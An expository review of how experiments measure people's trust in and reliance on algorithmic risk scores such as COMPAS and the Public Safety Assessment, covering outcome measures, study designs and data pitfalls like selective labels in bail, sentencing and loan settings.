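# Measuring trust in and reliance on algorithmic risk assessments: how the experiments are designed and how far their findings carry

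## Risk scores, advice and the basic experiment

An algorithmic risk assessment is a statistical model that estimates the probability of a bad outcome for one person, such as a defendant missing a court date or a borrower defaulting. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes and then apply it to new ones. Usually a judge, loan officer or doctor reads the score and makes the decision. In experiments on this step, researchers describe defendants, borrowers or patients to participants, show the score to some of the participants, and measure how it changes their answers.

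Much of this work concerns American criminal courts. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Department of Justice overview of practice, covers tools for pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation decisions. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) name sentencing and the "first appearance" hearing as the two most common settings. The first appearance comes before any conviction in the case. The judge decides whether to release the arrestee until the case is resolved, and on what conditions, and ordinarily weighs the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime in the meantime. The hearing is convenient for experiments because both risks concern events that later either happen or don't.

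### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

COMPAS, made by the private company Northpointe (now Equivant), has separate scales for general re-offending, violent re-offending and misconduct before trial. According to Stanford Law School (2019), the company developed the pretrial scale on only 2,831 felony defendants from a single county in Michigan. Outsiders cannot check the formula, and *Pretrial Assessments*, published by the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), quotes researchers who object that the company refuses to share the factors, the weights and the detailed validations.

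In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made COMPAS famous by arguing that the tool was biased against black defendants. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the following two years. Only 20% of the people predicted to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, publishes the whole scoring scheme. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors. One is age, and the rest concern the current charge and the person's record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. The PSA uses these factors to calculate separate point totals for failure to appear, new arrest and violent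 arrest. The first two totals, of which failure to appear uses only four factors, each convert to a grade from 1 to 6. The total for violent arrest becomes a flag that is either present or absent. A local table, the Release Conditions Matrix, then matches grades to suggested conditions of release, so the same grades can lead to different suggestions in different counties.

Nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released, which limits the data available for developing any pretrial risk assessment. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the developers began with 1,515,051 cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial.

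A grade is also easy to mistake for a probability. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts of New Mexico. Among defendants with the lowest grade for failure to appear, 90% came to court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest grade. A judge who sees "6 out of 6" might not guess that nearly half of these defendants come to court.

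Courts still use these tools widely, though the counts are incomplete. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties and cities, three of which have a start year of 2026. The list relies partly on self-reporting by jurisdictions, and it shows when a place adopted the PSA but not whether any place later dropped it. Severson and colleagues report that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had the PSA by December 2025. The PSA also has competitors, and California Courts' *Pretrial Release* offers validation reports on four different pretrial tools. The broad national figures date from about 2020, when two advocacy groups gathered data from jurisdictions in 46 states and the District of Columbia, including more than 1,000 counties. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*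 adds that few of the agencies the groups interviewed were monitoring whether the tools met their goals. Use appears to have grown since then. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025), in *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*, describe adoption as increasing, and the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems*, from October 2026, urges states to require a validated assessment at the earliest bail decision, but never as the sole basis for detention.

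### Why the score needs studying together with its user

All of these tools advise, and a judge may accept, modify or ignore the advice. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) drew the implication for research that a score's accuracy and fairness matter only indirectly, through their effect on the judge's decisions.

Their best example is Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. The actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. Even careful tests of the tool on past records would not have shown how little the release rate would change.

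Earlier research on how people use machines describes two opposite failures. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Green and Chen distinguish errors of omission, where the user fails to notice that the system has erred, from errors of commission, where the user follows the system without considering evidence against it. A judge makes an error of commission if she raises bail because of a high score and overlooks the page of the file showing that the old missed court date was a clerical mistake. In *algorithm aversion*, people tolerate an algorithm's errors less readily than the same errors from a person, and may abandon a tool that would have served them better than their own judgment. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the opposition back to a 1997 typology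 by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse.

These concepts describe real tendencies, but they predict opposite results, so one of them will fit almost any experimental outcome after the fact. They become useful only once someone has measured how closely people follow a particular score and how good that score is.

### Four numbers that describe a score

The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the predicted outcome happened. Green and Chen built their own risk assessment from the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% missed court, were arrested again, or both. Base rates vary by place. In the New Mexico data, 35% of defendants in one district failed to appear, compared with 21% in the other. Base rates also affect how often a warning is right. Only about 6% of the New Mexico defendants had a new violent charge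 or arrest, so a flag that picked out people at three times the average risk would still be wrong about more than four in five of them. The 20% figure for COMPAS in Broward County may be damning, but one can't tell without knowing how rare violent crime was in that group.

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted percentages match how often the outcome occurs. For example, if it scores 200 defendants at 30%, about 60 of them should miss court, and the match should be as close at every other score. A model can be calibrated without distinguishing between defendants. In a population with a base rate of 30%, a model that gives every defendant a score of 30% is perfectly calibrated.

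The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a model separates cases with the outcome from cases without it. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, with ties counting half. Suppose two defendants missed court, with scores of 60% and 30%, and three appeared, with scores of 40%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who appeared gives six pairs. The model orders all of them correctly except 30% against 40%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

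Real tools do worse than 0.83. Severson and colleagues cite values of 0.67 to 0.70 for the PSA in Kentucky. For Bernalillo County, New Mexico, they cite 0.64 for missed court dates and 0.57 for violence. Green and Chen's model reached 0.67 because they wanted a tool that resembled the ones in use, not the best possible one. At 0.67, the model puts roughly one pair in three in the wrong order, so participants in these experiments receive advice that is better than chance but often wrong.

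The *Brier score* grades a single forecast. In the version that Green and Chen use, higher is better:

Brier score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. For a defendant who violates no condition of release, a forecast of 0% scores 1, 50% scores 0.75 and 100% scores 0. (Many textbooks leave out the "1 −", so lower is better.) The average over many cases reflects both calibration and the ability to separate cases. It also varies within a narrow range. With a base rate of 29.8%, a participant who ignored every profile and always answered 30% would average 0.79, and one who always answered 50% would average 0.75. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between groups of participants is therefore less trivial than it looks.

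### Trust and reliance

The experiments have to distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech runs together. *Trust* is an attitude, the belief that the algorithm will help in an uncertain situation, while *reliance* is a behaviour, letting the algorithm's advice shape one's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers have measured each and stress that one does not substitute for the other.

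A person's trust in a risk score can differ from their reliance on it. A magistrate might think the score is crude, and say so on any questionnaire, yet follow it nearly every time because she has forty hearings before lunch, four minutes for each, and must explain in writing any release that departs from the score. She relies on the score without trusting it. A loan officer might consider his bank's default model excellent but set its score aside when an applicant shows him a signed contract for a new job, which the model has no field for, and decide based on the contract instead. He still trusts the model but has not relied on it in this case.

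Neither person is being irrational. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk, whatever they believe about it. If explaining the algorithm raises trust ratings by a point, the experimenter still does not know whether anyone's decisions changed. Even if they did, the new decisions may not be better, since following advice can be sensible or mistaken depending on the case.

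### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of these studies use a design borrowed from the psychology of advice. Bonaccio, in *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, credits it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the "judge", has to make a decision, and an "advisor" offers a recommendation that the judge is free to use or ignore. In an experiment on bail scores, the "judge" is typically a member of the public at a computer rather than a court judge, and the algorithm is the advisor. Psychologists had studied how an advisor's expertise, confidence and intentions affect the use of advice. Expertise and confidence carry over to algorithms fairly directly, as stated accuracy and stated certainty.

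In a typical trial, the participant reads about a 29-year-old man arrested for theft, with two earlier convictions and one missed court date. She estimates a 30% chance that he will miss court if released. The screen then shows the algorithm's score, 50%, and she may revise her estimate. She raises it to 40%, moving it half of the way from her first estimate to the algorithm's score. Researchers call this fraction the influence of the advice, or the weight of advice. The man is a real defendant from old records, so the experimenter knows whether he came to court.

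| Forecast | Brier score if he missed court | Brier score if he appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate, 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Final estimate, 40% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Algorithm's score, 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the defendant missed court, the advice improved her answer, and adopting it fully would have improved it more. If he appeared, she should have kept her first estimate. One trial can't show whether moving halfway was wise, so the experimenter needs many participants and many cases for each. Green and Chen collected 13,850 predictions from 554 people. They also changed the design so that one group saw the score together with the case and another never saw a score. They then compared the two groups instead of comparing each participant's answer with her own first estimate.

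The field then grew quickly. ProPublica's 2016 investigation set off a technical debate about whether scores like COMPAS were fair, and in 2018 Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with the predictions of untrained people recruited online. A year later, Green and Chen showed similar participants a risk score and found that they still predicted less accurately than the score alone. A courtroom trial was already under way by then. From the middle of 2017 until the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge the PSA in a randomly selected share of cases. Imai and colleagues, who analysed the preliminary data, describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Since about 2020, researchers have used the same designs to study advice from many kinds of AI system. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature from 2018 to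 the end of 2025 for studies that measure, by behaviour, whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They kept 22, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. The newest studies are turning to language models, whose answers, Ibrahim and colleagues observe, can be partly correct or can concern life choices for which there is no agreed standard of correctness. Bail cases have recorded outcomes, so they remain useful to experimenters who want to check every answer against a fact.

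## Choosing what participants are asked to answer

A court record can show whether a forecast came true, but experimenters do not always ask participants for one. They can show participants a defendant's profile and ask how likely he is to miss court, whether he will miss court, or whether to release him. A participant could consistently answer "40%", "no" and "detain" if she thinks he will probably appear but considers a 40% chance of a missed court date too high to accept.

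The second and third answers each require a cut-off, but the two are set differently. For a yes-or-no prediction, where all that counts is being right, the best cut-off is 50%. For a decision, it depends on how bad she considers each mistake. Suppose she thinks that releasing a man who then misses court is three times as bad as detaining a man who would have appeared. If p is the probability that he misses court, the expected harm is 3p for release and 1 − p for detention. Detention does less expected harm when 3p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 25%. A colleague who considers the two mistakes equally bad would detain only above 50%, even if they agreed completely about the facts.

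Asking participants for a probability gives the experimenter the most information. The experimenter can calculate a Brier score, check calibration and see an estimate move from 30% to 40%. But participants need some skill with numbers to answer this way, and their answers don't show what they would do about the risk.

Yes-or-no predictions are easier to give than percentages, and they yield two error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome for whom the participant wrongly predicted it. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome for whom the participant failed to predict it. Yes-or-no predictions also record less detail, since 51% and 95% both become "yes" and a shift from 30% to 45% stays a "no".

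Asking participants whether to release a defendant comes closest to a judge's work, but researchers cannot tell from any record whether the decision was right. A defendant who went on to miss court may still have had a good claim to release. And if participants decide differently after seeing a risk score, researchers cannot tell from the decisions alone whether the participants changed their minds about the risk or about how much risk should count.

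In early experiments, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked participants for yes-or-no predictions in their comparison with COMPAS, while Green and Chen (2019) asked for probabilities. Jung and colleagues (2020) also asked for probabilities and counted every estimate above 50% as a prediction of re-arrest. This conversion reflects participants' own yes-or-no judgments only if they would also have used 50% as the cutoff.

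### Probabilities and yes-or-no answers from the same people

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) tested this by asking participants for both answers about every case. The 531 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each judged 40 offenders. The cases came from Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing data on 117,464 Black and white offenders. The data show whether police rearrested each person within three years of release from prison or the start of supervision in the community, and the base rate was 41.9%.

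The researchers fitted their own risk assessment to 70% of these records and drew 3,523 offenders for the survey from the rest. The model's AUC was about 0.70, close to that of COMPAS and the PSA. Participants read a short paragraph giving an offender's race, sex, age, current charge and criminal history. They then estimated the likelihood of re-arrest on a slider from 0% to 100% and answered a yes-or-no question about whether the offender was re-arrested.

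The survey had three parts:

- For the first 14 offenders, participants saw no score and learned the true outcome after each answer.
- For the next 25, they saw the score but no longer learned the outcome. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a concurrent design, with the score and the profile on screen together, or a sequential design, in which the participant answered both questions, saw the score and could then revise. This comparison gave no evidence that seeing the score at the outset anchored people to it.
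- For the last offender, everyone saw the score immediately. The researchers wanted to know whether the two groups had come to answer differently, and found no substantial difference.

The score appeared only as a percentage, so participants never saw a yes-or-no prediction from the algorithm. The instructions gave them the base rate and explained calibration with a chart.

Payment rewarded honest answers to both questions. Participants received $1.50 for finishing and up to 20 cents more for each of the 25 cases with a score. The researchers graded 13 of these cases by the Brier score of the probability and 12 by whether the yes-or-no answer was right. In a case graded on the yes-or-no answer, someone who put the risk at 40% could expect to earn 12 cents for answering "no" (60% of 20 cents) and 8 cents for answering "yes". Participants could therefore expect to earn the most by predicting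 re-arrest when their own estimate was above 50% and no re-arrest when it was below.

Many participants did not consistently use 50% as the cut-off between predicting re-arrest and predicting no re-arrest. They predicted re-arrest in 26% of the cases that they rated below 50%. The opposite mismatch, a rating above 50% with a prediction of no re-arrest, occurred in 9.1% of cases. Participants predicted re-arrest in 44.1% of cases rated from 40% to 49% and in 90.8% of cases rated from 51% to 60%. Of the 531 participants, 172 always kept to the 50% cut-off and 298 kept to it in at least nine answers out of ten. Most did not apply any fixed cut-off, so an analyst can't fix the conversion from ratings to predictions by choosing a different cut-off.

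Fogliato and colleagues then calculated how far wrong the conversion would have led them:

| Measure | Probabilities converted at 50% | Actual yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| False positive rate | 40.8% | 49.2% |
| False negative rate | 40.4% | 32.0% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the converted answers understated false alarms. Among 1,000 offenders with no new arrest, they imply 408 false alarms, while participants actually raised 492. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed this gap. If converted answers suggest that people are less punitive than they seem, or that a score makes them more punitive, the choice of cut-off could be producing that result.

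Fogliato and colleagues suggest four reasons why someone might put the risk at 40% and then predict re-arrest: poor numeracy, a feeling that missing a re-arrest is the worse mistake, carelessness, and confusion about the slider, which they consider unlikely. Carelessness probably contributed, since the mismatch was more common among the fastest answers. But random slips should go in both directions, and participants erred towards re-arrest almost three times as often as away from it. This fits the idea that they considered missing a re-arrest the worse mistake. Acting on that feeling cost them little, since predicting re-arrest at an estimated risk of 45% reduced their expected pay by only 2 cents. If this explanation is right, some participants were already treating a request for a prediction more like a request for a decision.

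The finding does not seem to depend on the bonus or on the fine-grained slider. In an earlier pilot with 50 people, the researchers paid everyone a flat $10 and used a ten-step scale. Participants predicted re-arrest in 26.4% of the cases they placed in the 41–50% step or below. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) later re-analysed the main experiment with both kinds of answer on the same payoff scale. (It calls the yes-or-no prediction a "decision", although participants did not decide what to do with any offender.) Like the original analysis, it found that no fixed rule links participants' probabilities to their yes-or-no answers. It also found that participants did better at the probability task.

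The type of answer requested also affects measured reliance. Participants shifted their probability estimates substantially towards the score but rarely switched their yes-or-no answers to match it. They also reported revising their estimates far more often than their yes-or-no answers. An experimenter who had asked only the yes-or-no question might have concluded that people largely ignored the algorithm.

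### What a judge decides besides risk

The Pennsylvania data also record whether the judge sentenced each offender to incarceration, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare real sentences with their participants' predictions. The state's sentencing guidelines depend mainly on two scores, one for the gravity of the current offence and one for the offender's prior record. Judges may depart from the recommended range but must explain why in writing.

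The researchers fitted the same kind of statistical model to the judges' sentences and to the participants' predictions, with the two guideline scores, prior record and offence gravity, as inputs. Prior record mattered about equally for both. One more point raised the odds of incarceration by about 46% and the odds of a predicted re-arrest by about 43%. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Offence gravity mattered much more for the sentences than for the predictions. One more point raised the odds of incarceration by 63%, but the odds of a predicted re-arrest by only 5%.

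Drug cases illustrate the gap. Judges incarcerated 68% of offenders charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime, although the re-arrest rates were 47% and 45%. A perfect forecaster would therefore have predicted re-arrest at almost the same rate for both groups. The participants' predictions were also fairly similar, at 66% for felony offenders and 59% for the others. Because the re-arrests came after sentencing, time in prison might have lowered the felony re-arrest rate. Fogliato and colleagues consider this unlikely, and argue that even if it did, it could not explain such a large gap.

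A criminal sentence is partly a response to what the person has already done, which a question about re-arrest leaves out. Recruiting judges as participants would not fix this. Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges predicted risk much as their online participants did. But even if a score lowered a judge's estimate of the risk of re-arrest from 60% to 40%, researchers could not infer how the sentence would change, because it also depends on the seriousness of the offence, which would be the same as before.

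Prediction tasks capture less of a judge's job at sentencing than at a first appearance, where risk matters more. Even at a first appearance, judges also have to consider the defendant's liberty, his chance to prepare a defence and the hardship that detention causes his family. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision making, counts it as a limitation of laboratory studies that participants receive only information that is relevant to risk and consistent across cases.

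The omitted considerations can also favour a different decision from the one the score suggests. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges who received risk scores were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. These sentences would look like mistakes if they were graded as forecasts, but a judge who thinks youth makes an offender less blameworthy would consider them correct.

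Some departures from risk, though, are mistakes rather than value judgments. *Man and machine* describes court data in which judges released defendants with a 75% risk of crime at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. It also reports an estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. A lenient decision may reflect mercy or a misjudged risk, and an experimenter who collects only decisions can't tell which.

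### Separating a changed prediction from a changed decision

The same ambiguity affects experiments on scores. In one earlier study, 83 law students chose sentences for imaginary defendants. Those who saw a risk score gave the high-risk defendant a longer sentence and the low-risk defendant a shorter one. The score may have corrected their view of each defendant's risk, as supporters of these tools intend. It may instead have led them to give risk more weight in the sentence and everything else less, a change that no legislature has approved.

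Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to tell these effects apart. They recruited 2,140 participants on Mechanical Turk and assigned 1,040 to bail cases and 1,100 to applications for government home improvement loans. The loan setting involves a similar conflict of aims, because such programmes exist to help people on low incomes who cannot get affordable bank loans, and an official who avoided every likely default would defeat that purpose.

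Within each setting, the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see a risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation attached. They also randomly assigned three quarters of the participants to make decisions about 30 people each, either to release or detain defendants or to approve or reject loan applications. The other quarter estimated the risk for 40 people each, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. All the cases in a setting came from the same pool of 300 real defendants or 300 real borrowers.

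No participant did both tasks. Asking someone to estimate a risk before each decision would have put risk at the front of her mind whether or not she saw a score, and might have hidden the very effect under study. Green and Chen instead borrowed the estimates of one group to interpret the decisions of another. They took the average prediction for each defendant or borrower, about 18 predictions with the score and 18 without, and treated it as the risk that the decision-makers perceived under the same condition. They then fitted a model of this form:

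log-odds of a negative decision = a + b × risk + s × (c + d × risk)

A negative decision means detention or a rejected loan. Risk is the perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, and s is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. The full model also allows for differences between individual participants and cases. If a score changes only people's predictions, c and d should both be zero, because defendants who seem equally risky should be treated the same with or without a score. A positive c alone would mean that decisions are harsher at every level of perceived risk when participants see the score, while a positive d would mean that their decisions respond more strongly to perceived risk.

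For bail, the estimates were a = −2.74, b = 0.60, c = −1.14 and d = 0.27. Take a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%. Without the score, the log-odds are −2.74 + 3 × 0.60 = −0.94, which corresponds to a 28% chance of detention. With the score, they are −0.94 − 1.14 + 3 × 0.27 = −1.27, or about 22%. The fitted model gives the following rates at other levels of perceived risk:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
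|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In bail cases, the score made participants' decisions more sensitive to risk, so they treated defendants who seemed safe more leniently and those who seemed dangerous more harshly. In loan cases, it made participants more cautious with all applicants.

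Both risk scores passed the usual test by making participants' predictions more accurate. The average Brier score, reversed so that 1 is perfect and 0 is worst, rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for bail and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. The loan score also corrected a strong tendency to overestimate defaults, lowering the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, even though one would expect such a drop in perceived risk to lead to many more approvals.

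To estimate the lost benefit, Green and Chen applied their fitted models to 4,231 other borrowers. If the score had changed only predictions, rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. Including the change in how people weighed risk, rejections would have risen to 23.2%, which is 8.3 percentage points higher. In the same analysis for bail, whether the change in weighing is an improvement depends on how much one cares about the racial gap in detention. The change would lower detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, but widen the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

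Participants who had seen a score gave more weight to risk in their decisions, but they seemed unaware of the change. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than participants who had not seen a score.

This finding depends on estimates of the decision-makers' perceived risk that were taken from a separate group of participants, who predicted risk instead of deciding on loans. Only the predictors received a bonus for accuracy, so they may have paid closer attention to the score. If so, the decision-makers' perceived risk fell by less than the estimated 14 points, and their usual caution would look like increased caution. Green and Chen reply that nearly half of the borrowers whose perceived risk fell were rejected at a higher rate when participants saw the score. They find it implausible that, for so many borrowers, the score lowered the predictors' estimates but raised the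 decision-makers'.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because even if the decision-makers had ignored the score completely, chance alone would have raised the rejection rate for about half of the borrowers. Another of their results is more persuasive. Borrowers whose perceived risk fell furthest also tended to fare better with the decision-makers, so the decision-makers did use the score. If they had only used it less, rejections should still have dropped somewhat, but they didn't. The direction of the loan result is therefore probably right, but 8.3 points may be too high.

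The bail result has a different weakness, since a score could steepen the curve without changing anyone's values. Suppose participants put a defendant's risk at 60% on average, but individual estimates range from 30% to 90%. Those near 30% will release him. If a score draws everyone towards 60%, more of them will detain him, and the curve will steepen. Green and Chen consider a related possibility, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They reject it mainly because loan rejections rose even for borrowers who seemed safe, where greater confidence should have reduced rejections. Participants' ratings of their own confidence did not change either. But the argument from loans applies to bail only if the score worked the same way in both settings, and judging by the curves, it may not have.

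Chance is a less likely explanation. Before the main experiment in May 2020, the researchers repeated a smaller trial from December 2019 with new participants and the same 100 defendants, and the detention rates for individual defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two trials. This shows that online participants behave consistently, but not that judges or loan officers would behave the same way.

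### Matching the request to the claim

The rule for a new experiment is to request the kind of answer that the claim is about, and never to derive one kind from another. In practice this means:

| Claim | What to request |
|---|---|
| A score makes people's estimates of risk more accurate | Probabilities, with and without the score |
| A score changes how many false alarms people raise | Yes-or-no predictions, with and without the score |
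| A score changes who goes free or gets a loan | Decisions, with and without the score |
| A score changes how much risk counts in a decision | Decisions from one group and probabilities from another, each with and without the score |

Testing the last claim costs the most because it requires four groups instead of two, and enough predictions about each case to make the average reliable. An experimenter could save money by asking the same people for both answers, as Fogliato and colleagues did. This suited their purpose, which was to learn how a person's probability relates to the same person's yes-or-no answer. It would be a poor choice for someone who suspects that thinking about risk itself changes the decision.

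Asking for a decision is also of little use if participants have information only about risk. Given a profile that lists only age, charge and criminal record, they may simply estimate the danger and call the result "detain" or "release". If the claim concerns how people balance risk against liberty or need, the case has to include details that bear on liberty or need.

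## Building the cases participants judge

Most experimenters build their cases from old records of real people. They choose a dataset, keep the people whose outcomes are known, draw a sample, pick the facts to show and write them up as a description. Any of these steps can make participants look better or worse compared with the algorithm than they really are. The best-known example is a 2018 study that compared COMPAS with members of the public. Later researchers repeated the comparison with other cases and got a different result.

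### Dressel and Farid's comparison with COMPAS

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked whether COMPAS predicts re-offending better than people with no training. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's Broward County data and divided them into 20 sets of 50. They recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 for each set.

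Every description followed the same template, which gave the defendant's sex, age and current charge, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. It also included a sentence explaining the charge. Participants answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" After each answer they learned whether they were right and saw their accuracy so far. They earned $1, plus $5 if their final accuracy was above 65%. Another 400 people judged the same defendants with race added to the description. Nobody saw a COMPAS score, so the study compares people with an algorithm but does not measure their reliance on one.

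Participants who weren't shown the defendant's race were right 62.1% of the time on average. For the formal comparison, Dressel and Farid averaged the median participant's accuracy across the 20 sets, which gave 62.8% against 65.2% for COMPAS. The gap was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). They also took the majority view of the 20 people who had judged each defendant. The majority was right 67.0% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS, and its AUC was 0.71 against 0.70. Showing participants the defendant's race made no significant difference. Dressel and Farid concluded that the results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction".

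The pooled figure describes a committee of 20, but a bail judge decides alone, so the individual figures are the relevant comparison. COMPAS scored two or three points higher than individual participants. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues raised this objection, among others, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*.

Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same answers. Individual participants ranged from 38% to 80% correct, which Bansak took as a warning against relying on any one person. But most of that spread could be luck. Someone with a true accuracy of 62% who answers 50 questions will often score 7 points above or below it, and among 400 such people, one or two will score 20 points away from it.

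Bansak also treated the share of participants who answered "yes" as the group's estimate of the probability that a defendant would re-offend, and compared it with statistical models that used the same seven facts. The models were better calibrated. The group produced too many values near 0% and 100%, which Bansak read as overconfidence. But if all 20 participants privately put a defendant's risk at 60%, all 20 would answer "yes" and the group's estimate would be 100%. The analysis shows that the share of "yes" answers is a poor risk score, but it can't show that any participant was overconfident, because none of them stated a probability.

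### What the records count as an outcome

Many experimenters use ProPublica's data because they are public and contain both COMPAS scores and outcomes. But the economist Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the data contain a serious error. ProPublica correctly dropped people without a new offence if they had been scored less than two years before the data ended, but it kept people with a new offence who had been scored just as recently. The most recently scored defendants therefore appear in the data only if they re-offended. Barenstein's correction lowered the two-year base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

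The error matters less for comparing people with COMPAS than for judging how well either predicts reoffending. Barenstein found that it barely affected the false positive rate, the false negative rate or overall accuracy. In Dressel and Farid's sample the base rate was 48%, so always answering "no" would have been right in 52% of cases, and the participants' 62% looks like a clear improvement. At the corrected base rate, always answering "no" would be right in about 64% of cases. Participants with the same error rates as before would be right in about 62%, and COMPAS would be barely more accurate than always answering "no".

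Court data also record arrests or charges, not crimes. Dressel and Farid asked participants whether the defendant would commit a crime but graded their answers by whether he was arrested again. A participant who correctly expects a man to go on selling drugs is marked wrong if the police never catch him. This error can differ by race, because people of different races may be arrested at different rates for the same conduct. Fogliato and colleagues make this point about their Pennsylvania data, where 51% of Black offenders and 37.1% of white offenders had a new arrest. They asked participants explicitly about re-arrest, which makes the grading fair to the participants, but even perfect predictions of re-arrest may still be biased as predictions of crime.

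The definition can vary between datasets that appear to measure the same thing. A later experiment by Lin and colleagues took outcomes from four sources, three of which counted new arrests, while the fourth counted only a return to prison or jail. Experimenters who pool such datasets or compare their base rates need to check which event each one records.

### People whose outcomes nobody observed

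A bail judge sees every defendant who comes to court, but an experimenter can grade predictions only for those the judge released, because the judge's decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

The missing outcomes of detained defendants bias the sample as well as shrinking it, because judges decide whom to release partly on information the dataset doesn't record. Suppose 1,000 defendants have records that look identical, each with three missed court dates. Judges release 400 of them, mostly people with a steady job or a relative who promises to bring them to court, and 25% of these miss their next date. Of the 600 detained, 50% would have missed it if released. The true rate for this kind of record is therefore 40%, but the rate in the dataset is 25%.

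Suppose the risk for one of these profiles is 40% among all the defendants a judge sees, but 25% among those who were released. A participant who answers "40%" is right about the defendants a judge sees, but she will be scored as too harsh because the experimenter has outcomes only for released defendants. A model trained on the same records will predict 25% and look well calibrated, because it is tested on released defendants too. If she then moves her estimate towards the model's, her measured accuracy will improve even though her estimate has become less accurate for the defendants a judge sees.

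Sampling cases differently can't fix this, because the missing outcomes don't exist. An experimenter could estimate them with a statistical model, but would then be grading participants against another algorithm's predictions, which might well resemble the advice. Limiting the claim to defendants whom judges released is safer. Experiments that ask for decisions without grading them can also include detained defendants, and probably should if the claim concerns who is released.

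The problem is smaller in sentencing data. The Pennsylvania records include people whom judges incarcerated, because the follow-up of a prisoner starts on release. However, people still serving long sentences have no outcome yet.

### The base rate and the constant answer

Even a random sample can have a different base rate from the full dataset. In Dressel and Farid's study, the rate was 48% in the sample and 45% in the dataset. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this with *stratified* sampling, which draws separately from each group so that the sample keeps the groups' proportions. They stratified by race, sex, age and re-arrest, and their sample's re-arrest rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the rate in the full data.

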